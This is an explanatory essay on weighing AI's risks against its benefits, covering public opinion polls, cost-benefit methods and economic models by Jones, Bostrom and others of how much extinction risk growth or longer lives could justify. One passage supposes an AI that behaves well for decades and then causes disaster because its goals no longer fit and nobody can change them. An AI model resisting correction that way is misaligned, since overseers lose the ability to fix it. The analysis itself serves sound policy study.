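# Weighing the risks of AI against its benefits, and why visible benefits matter for policy

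## What it means to weigh AI's risks against its benefits

People debating how strictly governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI) usually weigh its harms against its benefits. The harms include lost jobs, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The benefits include faster economic growth, better medicine and many small conveniences. Economists' standard method for such comparisons is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the expected gains and losses of a choice in a single unit, usually money or years of life. US agencies have had to consider the costs and benefits of their major regulations since President Reagan ordered them to in 1981.

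Members of the public also weigh AI's risks against its benefits, though informally, and many in the United States conclude that the risks are greater. A popular explanation is that they see few concrete benefits, meaning gains that a person has now, can notice and can trace to AI. To someone who gets nothing from a technology, even a small risk seems not worth taking, and strict rules seem to sacrifice little. This explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. Understanding the formal comparison helps show where.

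### How the sum works

Analysts weigh an uncertain harm by multiplying its size by its probability. A 2% chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people has an expected value of 100 deaths. This is an average over many such gambles, since in any one case either 5,000 people die or nobody does. Averages suit an agency that makes hundreds of decisions and can expect good and bad outcomes to balance out. They are less suited to judging the risk of extinction, because no later outcome could make up for it.

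Weighing deaths against dollars then requires a common unit. US regulators use the value of a statistical life, the sum a society will spend to prevent one expected death. Despite the name, the figure is not a price on any particular person. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. On average, one of them will die. If each would pay $142 to eliminate the risk, the group would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012 as prices and incomes rose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) long used about $11.7 million, according to the New York Law Journal (2026).

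In 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain, but it continued to count industry's costs in dollars. The agency says it still considers health. But the environmental law scholar Richard Revesz argues in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that benefits without a number are easier to ignore. The EPA had earlier estimated that cutting fine-particle pollution saved more than 230,000 lives a year. AI policy has a more basic problem, because nobody has agreed on numbers for either a chance of extinction or an hour saved on email.

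Finally, a choice can only be judged against the alternatives, and it is easy to report only half of that comparison. President Trump and the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, advertised $1.3 trillion in savings from dropping vehicle emissions standards. The New York Law Journal points out that the same table listed about $1.4 trillion in extra costs without the standards, for fuel, repairs, insurance and the like. With AI, the alternative matters for harms as much as for savings. If a criminal could already find the same instructions in a library, an AI model that repeats them adds little risk, and only that added risk (the marginal risk) should be counted.

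The numbers in this example are invented. A company has an AI system that gives medical advice and will be useful for one year, until a better one replaces it on a fixed date. Over the full year, it would save people $3 billion worth of time and prevent 200 deaths, a benefit worth another $2 billion at $10 million per death. It also has a 2% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would kill 5,000 people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion. A regulator could require one month of testing, which would cost $50 million and cut the chance of the flaw to 0.5%, or three months, which would cost $100 million and cut it to 0.1%. Each month of testing would also mean losing a twelfth of the year's benefits.

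| Choice (invented figures, $ million) | Benefits | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Test for one month | 4,583 | 50 | 250 | 4,283 |
| Test for three months | 3,750 | 100 | 50 | 3,600 |

Every other option in the table looks very good compared with never releasing the system. Compared with releasing it now, testing for a month first gains $283 million, while testing for three months loses $400 million, even though that is by far the safest way to release it.

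### Three questions that sound like one

The question "Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks?" can be about AI as a whole, meaning whether the world would be better off with the technology than without it. In the example, the world is better off with AI by $4 billion, even with no testing.

Weighing risks against benefits can also mean judging one more step, such as a release, a rule or a delay. The company will collect most of the $4 billion whether or not it spends another month testing, so the question is whether that month prevents enough harm to justify the delay, and it does. A rule that slows down a technology can therefore be worth having even when the technology is well worth having too. An enthusiast who answers a proposed testing requirement with a list of diseases AI might cure is defending AI as a whole, which the requirement doesn't threaten. A critic who answers a proposed release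 with everything bad about AI also fails to address the specific proposal. The Stanford economist Charles Jones separates the value of AI from the value of making it safer. His models can justify a startling amount of extinction risk if growth is fast enough, but he also says, "Any investments in reducing that risk are really valuable," in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

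The table also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Its totals would be the same if all the saved time went to wealthy patients and the hidden flaw killed only poor ones. Economists sometimes point out that when the total is positive, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but nothing makes them do so, and voters know this. "Disruption has winners and losers," the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026). He thinks many Americans judge from the last 20 years of technology that they won't be among the winners. SIEPR quotes Jones's related worry that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, who has to bear the same risk.

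### Benefits people have and benefits people notice

The benefits discussed so far are measured ones, but voters respond to perceived benefit, the gain they believe a technology brings, and the two can differ widely. In one field study, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour, and the least experienced resolved 34% more. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites this as evidence of how AI benefits ordinary people. That may be right, but a caller whose problem was solved slightly sooner may not know that AI was involved, and the worker may notice only a higher quota. People can also perceive a benefit that doesn't exist, as when a patient trusts a chatbot's bad advice.

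Benefit to oneself also differs from benefit to society. Someone can find AI useful at work and think it bad for the country, or get nothing from it and still hope it cures cancer. Pollsters ask about both, so it helps to check which one a figure measures before quoting it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. A Pew Research Center poll, quoted in Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, found that 17% expected AI to do net good for society over two decades.

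### The missing-benefits argument

With these distinctions in hand, the popular explanation comes apart into four premises:

1. The public sees few concrete benefits from AI.
2. Perceived benefit governs how much risk people accept.
3. The risk people accept governs how much regulation they support.
4. Public support changes policy.

The conclusion of the missing-benefits argument is that AI faces pressure for restrictions partly because its benefits are hard to see, and that the pressure would ease if people saw more of them. The argument depends on all four of its premises, so doubt about any one of them weakens it. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

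The invented medical system shows why the argument appeals. Suppose the public notices all of the danger but only a tenth of the benefits, or $500 million. Releasing the system now then looks like a loss of $500 million, which is worse than a ban. The three-month test, which was a waste of $400 million on the full figures, now seems the best choice, with a perceived net gain of $225 million compared with $158 million for the one-month test. The public is rational and well informed about risk, but it doesn't see most of the benefits lost to delay.

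But with the same figures, if the public came to see every dollar of benefit, it would drop the three-month test and the ban but still prefer the one-month test to no test. Visible benefits weaken the case for rules that sacrifice a lot of benefit much more than the case for those that sacrifice little. Real people may not reason this way, however. Psychologists have evidence for an affect heuristic, in which a person judges both risk and benefit from one overall feeling about a thing. In that case, a pleasant experience with AI might reduce support for every kind of rule.

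Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes perhaps the fullest version of the argument. It says AI's technical achievements "haven't translated into felt benefits" for most people because developers have concentrated on tools that help companies cut costs, and that the resulting hostility could do to AI what the antinuclear movement did to nuclear power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2026 that AI would lose "even the social permission" to use scarce energy unless it improved things like health and education (TechRadar, *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers to get to a point where we*). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, blames a shortage of products that regular people can love, such as an affordable doctor on demand. Of 175 start-ups at Y Combinator, the start-up investor on whose board he sits, he counted 159 building for businesses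 (ITPro, *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky says companies need to start building useful AI*).

These complaints are slightly different. Nadella worries that the benefits may not exist yet, in which case the remedy is to produce some. Chesky thinks developers are building for the wrong customers. Reason wants developers to solve real problems "in visible ways", and governments to publish rankings of which models have done the most public good, which would help only if there were already benefits to show. The argument also suits people who sell AI, because it treats the public's hostility as a reason to ship more products. It leaves open whether the public might be right about the risks.

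There are other explanations for the same hostility. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* describes a cycle that cars and television also went through, in which advocates promise wide benefits, problems accumulate, people demand action, and policymakers respond with rules. Many people saw the benefits of cars and still wanted them regulated. Distrust may matter as well. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and better AI products would not obviously change that.

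The fourth premise already has some support. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. It also reports that analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". But blocking a building in one town is very different from passing a national law on AI models. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper by the Centre for Future Generations with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, points to AI's low salience, meaning that it matters little to voters compared with other issues. The paper argues that elites and institutions largely decide policy on such issues, whatever majorities tell pollsters.

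### What people want from the argument

AI's supporters warn that public hostility can lead to excessive rules. "A hostile public produces hostile politics," City Journal writes, listing moratoria, punitive taxes, licensing schemes and local vetoes among the results. It recommends spreading AI's capabilities as widely as possible and arguing for data centres in terms of tangible local benefit. Gradient Flow's *Why Data Centers Became the Face of the AI Backlash* observes that a car factory has workers and suppliers to speak up for it, while no comparable group of ordinary people says its livelihood depends on the next data centre.

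People who want stronger safety rules see the same unease as a chance to build support. The Centre for Future Generations finds that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation and that nearer harms, especially job losses, raise more concern. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* expresses hope for a coalition between those who fear advanced AI and those who think the industry oversells it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, presents the issue as one of democracy, in which companies and investors shape rules that bind everyone else. That complaint would remain even if AI produced many useful products. But if the missing-benefits argument is right, some support for stronger rules rests only on the absence of benefits and will fade as they arrive.

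A third group thinks visible benefits would make good rules easier to adopt. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations comes close to this view in *The Coming AI Backlash*. He wants safety testing before release, and he also wants taxes, income support and retraining to share AI's gains, because otherwise the backlash will grow until it overwhelms any permissive policy. He fears that legislators who wait will write hasty rules after a crisis, and that those rules could fail to protect people and still wreck American competitiveness. The Economist's *Voters are turning on AI* also urges governments to share the benefits as widely as possible.

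According to an article in Social Europe, a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the pollster Mandate is evidence that people can use AI, see its benefits and still want it regulated. The differences between countries are consistent with the missing-benefits argument, since 65% of Spaniards use a chatbot weekly, compared with 37% of Britons, and Britons are more likely than continental Europeans to say AI already harms society. But these differences could equally arise because Europeans have so far experienced fewer of AI's downsides, such as giant data centres nearby, which the article also notes. The article argues that the kind of rules people want differs by country, with Americans and Britons wanting restraints on a technology they already judge harmful, and continental Europeans wanting guardrails around one they haven't made up their minds about.

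## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Economists can apply cost-benefit analysis to human extinction if they are willing to compare the value of a year of life with a year's income. Charles Jones does so in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024). He asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. His answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. It can be 40 years, with a 1-in-3 chance of extinction, or four and a half years, with a 4% chance.

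### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption (what the average person spends on goods and services in a year) grow at rate g. Each year of running the AI also carries a probability δ of extinction. If society runs it for T years, consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where e is about 2.718. Society then switches the AI off and lives at the new level of consumption forever. To keep the algebra simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

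Let u(c) stand for utility, the wellbeing a person gets from a year at consumption c, and let death count as zero. Society should choose the T that makes expected wellbeing as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the weight given to the distant future would scale this whole expression up or down, so they don't affect the best T. What matters is the effect of one more year. It brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also brings extra consumption of g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) of wellbeing. The year is worth it if

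δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) usually rises. Society should run the AI until v(c) reaches g/δ and then stop.

In the United States today, v is about 6. Regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, and a typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000, roughly a sixth of that. The figure is approximate. Jones uses $56,000 for consumption in a later paper, which would lower v to about 4.5. Combining that $56,000 with the Department of Transportation's current $14.2 million per life would bring v back above 6.

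Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual US rate. If a year of life is initially worth six years' consumption (v = 6), starting the AI makes sense only if the annual extinction risk is below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones considers risks of 2% and 1%. At 2%, the growth rate divided by the risk (g/δ) is 5, which is already below v, so society should never run the AI. At 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

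### Why the value of extra money matters so much

How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists write it as γ and also call it risk aversion. With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

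If today's consumption is set to 1, log utility gives v(c) = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and a 1% annual risk of extinction over that time gives a 33% chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI at 1% annual risk | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years at 2% annual risk |
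|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

Small changes in the risk also matter a lot. By the same formula, an annual risk of 1.5% would cut the 40-year run to less than seven years.

When γ is above 1, utility also has a ceiling. With γ = 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units of wellbeing, and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7. Someone whose income would otherwise stay the same should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death to become infinitely rich, because a 6-in-7 chance of 7 units is worth 6. Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year without AI. That growth would bring people part of the way to the ceiling, so the most they should risk falls to about 7%. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds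 "unappealing", as will most people.

Rich people should accept less extinction risk than poor people, because a year of life is worth more, relative to consumption, to someone who already consumes a lot. With γ = 2, this relative value, v, is 2.5 for a person who consumes half the US average and 13 for a person who consumes twice the average. With 10% growth and a 2% annual risk, the poorer person would run the AI for about five years, while the richer person would refuse to run it even at a 1% risk. By this logic, the founders of AI companies should be the most cautious people. But in *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) suspect that these leaders have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk, and warn that a few of them may make the choice for everyone.

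Applied to a perfectly calculating citizen, the same condition expresses the missing-benefits argument in algebra. Someone who expects AI to raise their own consumption by 0.6% a year should accept an annual extinction risk of at most 0.1%, and someone who expects no gain should accept no risk.

### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease, and Jones's second model includes this possibility. In the model, society either adopts AI permanently, facing a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or does without it. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, first with current death rates and then with AI halving them, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

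| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives are worth far more than infinite consumption, because the utility from consumption has an upper limit, while a longer life adds more of what extinction would take away. In the model, the future counts for 1% less each year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so a person's future is worth 1/0.02, or 50, years of life today. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of extinction would bring it back down to 50, so longer lives alone can justify a risk of at most about 25%.

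The comparison is all or nothing, which overstates AI's benefits. If slower, safer research would eventually produce the same cures, AI should get credit only for saving the people who would have died waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence centres on these deaths.

Caring more about the distant future doesn't always make people more cautious about AI. When Jones gives future years more weight, the largest acceptable risk for infinite wealth with γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%. If AI also lengthens lives, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. This result depends heavily on adding up wellbeing across everyone who will ever live. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony lets AI double population growth and finds a largest acceptable risk between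 8% and 52%, depending on how much additional people add to total wellbeing.

### Paying to make AI safer

*The A.I. Dilemma* treats the risk as fixed and asks whether AI is worth it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI regardless, and asks what society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade or two is at least 0.3%. If they are right, a comparable sacrifice could make sense, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount for Covid.

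The value of a statistical life supports the same conclusion. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year. But the money is only worth spending if it lowers the risk, and nobody knows how much it would.

Jones's main example has a 1% risk that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of GDP.

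Since all of these inputs are guesses, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values, letting the extinction risk vary from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs, and zero in a third of them, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk reach 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. That is more than $310 billion, according to an article for Stanford's business school by Dave Gilson (2026), in which Jones says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

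However, these percentages look too high given Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. At $10 million per life, lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the equation seems to weigh the benefits against one year of spending, though people would pay for ten. With all ten years counted, the recommended spending in the main example would be 15.8% of GDP only if the risk were about 10%. At a 1% risk, it would be zero.

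There is still a good case for spending a lot to reduce the risk. Spending 1% of US GDP for ten years would cost about $3 trillion. With 340 million American lives valued at $10 million each, the spending would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, that seems a modest goal for $3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future.

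Governments spend less on preventing extinction than Jones's example would justify. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Judith Chevalier estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion on asteroid defence, on a generous count. She estimates that this cuts the chance of a collision that would wipe out the country's population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's example would suggest. Asteroid defence is popular, so public opposition doesn't explain the low spending. Chevalier suggests that people may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, or may not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths. Countries can also leave the spending to each other. With AI, she says, poorer countries that need growth more might take extra risks while richer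 ones hold back.

Her calculation shows what governments have been willing to pay, which is weak evidence about what they should pay. People may also value avoiding extinction more than the sum of individual deaths implies. Jones's method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and he acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse.

Jones's two papers are compatible, although their answers can sound far apart. Growiec and Prettner's figures illustrate this. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate (the rate at which future wellbeing counts for less), their imagined planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction if the only alternative were to do without AI. The same planner would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% chance of extinction while keeping the AI.

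In practice the two decisions may be harder to separate. The economist Joshua Gans says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. Danial Lashkari argues in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most safety proposals also affect how AI develops. If they are right, society can't just spend money on safety and keep all the growth.

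### How far to trust the numbers

Jones says his 1% and 2% annual risks are "completely made up." He chose them to show how the answer changes, and he doesn't claim to know whether society should stop AI. Expert estimates don't narrow the risk down much. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of the total probability of doom from AI that run from less than 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through 0.38% (a group of skilled forecasters) and 10–20% (Elon Musk) to about 50% (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) and more than 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). With γ = 2 and 10% growth, Jones's limit is 4.9%, which would justify going ahead on the forecasters' estimate but not on Musk's. If AI also doubled lifespans, the limit would be 29%, which is above Musk's estimate but still below Hinton's. Lashkari warns that the survey of AI researchers may reflect how the questions were framed.

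The evidence on curvature (γ) also conflicts. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, in line with most of the estimates they cite of how individuals treat risk. Lashkari gets a lower number from how the value of a statistical life changes with income. Studies suggest that it rises by between 0.5% and 1% when incomes rise by 1%. In Jones's model that percentage equals γ + 1/v, so with v at 6, γ is only about 0.3 to 0.8.

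With a curvature as low as γ = 0.5, 10% growth and a 1% annual extinction risk lead to the strange conclusion that society should never switch the AI off. Each extra year raises expected wellbeing, even as the chance that anyone is still alive shrinks towards zero.

Studies of the small risks individuals accept probably can't settle how much extinction risk a whole society should accept. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about their own method, which uses one number for both how people spread their spending over time and how willing they are to risk everyone's lives.

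Their main result is much more cautious than Jones's. With γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and AI that raises growth to 30% a year, they find that society should accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. But this limit depends on placing an extremely high value on life. Their tables imply that a year of life is worth roughly 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. Using six in the same model would raise the limit to about 16%.

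Their point about timing is more persuasive. Jones treats the extinction risk as coming all at once, but an AI could behave well for decades and then cause a disaster, for instance because its goals no longer fit the world and nobody can change them. Surviving the launch of such an AI would not mean that the danger had passed. The danger might also grow along with the economy.

In Jones's simplest model in *The AI Dilemma*, the economy grows only while the AI is running. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI, so switching the AI off sacrifices less growth. With nearly logarithmic utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2, it falls from 4.5 years to zero.

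Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In most of the cases he tries, it lowers that value slightly, by around 0.4% at worst, because growth arrives later. A pause helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and even then, whether it helps depends on the curvature of utility.

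### Waiting when mistakes are permanent

In Jones's simplest model, society can switch the AI off whenever it likes. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that some industries can't abandon even after it proves harmful. Their example is chatbots in schools, which might be impossible to remove even if they turned out to harm learning.

In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. In their example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. If 20 years pass without one, the chance falls to about 8%. An industry should switch when the immediate gain in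 output is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The industries that could do the least damage should therefore switch first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

In their example, the switch takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. It takes almost 60 if the new one improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the possible damage is small compared with the output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead.

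These long waits depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The two technologies start out equally good, so society loses almost nothing by waiting at first. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% in the example, so it can't be applied to Jones's 10% growth. And it assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that if people had to use AI to find out what goes wrong, a long wait would teach them much less, and small trials would make more sense.

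Their case for regulation is stronger. Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early, and perhaps in the wrong industries first. For example, a social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. Taxes that differ by industry could correct this, or regulators could keep AI out of the most dangerous uses until it has a longer safety record. Gans argues in a separate paper that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. That approach can't work for extinction, because no one would be alive to hold the companies liable.

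### Planning for the worst case

All of these models need a probability of disaster, and some scholars doubt that expected values are the right guide when nobody can estimate that probability. In work on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected loss can be infinite if the probabilities of increasingly bad outcomes shrink slowly enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises broad versions of the precautionary principle because precautions create risks of their own, but he defends planning for the worst case when facing some catastrophes whose probabilities are unknown. The judge Richard Posner stayed closer to cost-benefit analysis. According to Jones, Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid existential risks.

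Weitzman's result doesn't carry over directly to Jones's model, which counts death as zero and so makes the worst possible loss finite. Worst-case planning still applies, and Lashkari suggests one form: list every plausible probability of extinction, assume the worst of them, and choose the best policy for that. If the plausible annual risks in Jones's model run from 1% to 2%, society should plan for 2% and never run the AI. If they run from 0.1% to 1%, it should plan for 1% and, with γ = 2, run the AI for 4.5 years. People would then disagree about which probabilities are plausible enough to include, and anyone who includes Yudkowsky's 95% will never build advanced AI, whatever its benefits.

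Growiec and Prettner note that going without AI also carries a risk of extinction, which AI might prevent by developing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament. They still think the danger from AI whose goals conflict with ours is several orders of magnitude greater than the dangers AI could remove.

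## The cost of delay in lives not saved

Without advanced AI, everyone alive today will almost certainly die, most of them from ageing or disease. A sufficiently capable AI might be able to prevent those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, so delaying such an AI by a month could mean five million deaths that it would have prevented. These deaths are the largest part of the cost of delay, the benefits lost when a technology arrives later.

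In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to work out how long it is worth delaying superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He thinks building one is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison some critics make. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will probably kill them within months. A healthy person who plays Russian roulette has nothing comparable to gain. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how dangerous the surgery is, how much life it could add, and whether a better surgeon will be available soon.

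Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But without superintelligence, people would die one at a time while their children and grandchildren carried on, whereas the deaths Yudkowsky and Soares warn of would leave nobody. Most of the argument over Bostrom's paper is about how much that difference matters.

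### Launching now or never

Bostrom's first model has only two options, launching a superintelligence now or never building one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

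(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. At 97%, a person would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 years, which averages to 42 years, slightly more than 40.

The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds only 20 years. Then (1 − x) × 60 has to be greater than 40, so x has to be below 33%. The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are how good a year of life is before and after. In the main example, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to 98.6%. With only 20 extra years, doubling the quality of life would raise it from 33% to 67%.

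These limits count a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses later in the paper, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18. The limit then falls from 97% to 44%, or from 33% to 15% if the gain is 20 years. Jones's finding that longer lives alone could justify a risk of about 25% fits this pattern, since he discounts the future and assumes that lifespans only double.

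### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. But 2.5% of people in the model die each year before the launch and miss their chance of a much longer life.

Suppose the risk of annihilation starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. The 2.5% of people who die that year had a 50% chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths cost only 1.25 points, and the wait is clearly worth it. But each further year removes less risk than the last. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year would lower it by just under 2 points while costing about as much in deaths. That is the best time to launch. In general, the best delay is

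t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the starting risk and r is the rate at which it falls (−ln(1 − g), if a share g of the risk disappears each year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
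| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, but deaths that year amount to a loss of 1.25 points, so there is no reason to wait. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers finish most of the safety work quickly, so a long wait is unnecessary. The longest worthwhile delay from a starting risk of 50% is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

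The advice for slow progress is unsettling because it means that a society with a 50% chance of destroying itself, and little idea how to reduce that chance, should go ahead immediately. This makes sense only if the people deciding have nothing to lose except their own remaining years.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways, each of which changes the best delay:

| Assumptions (each row keeps those above it) | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
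|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Each year counts 3% less than the last | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

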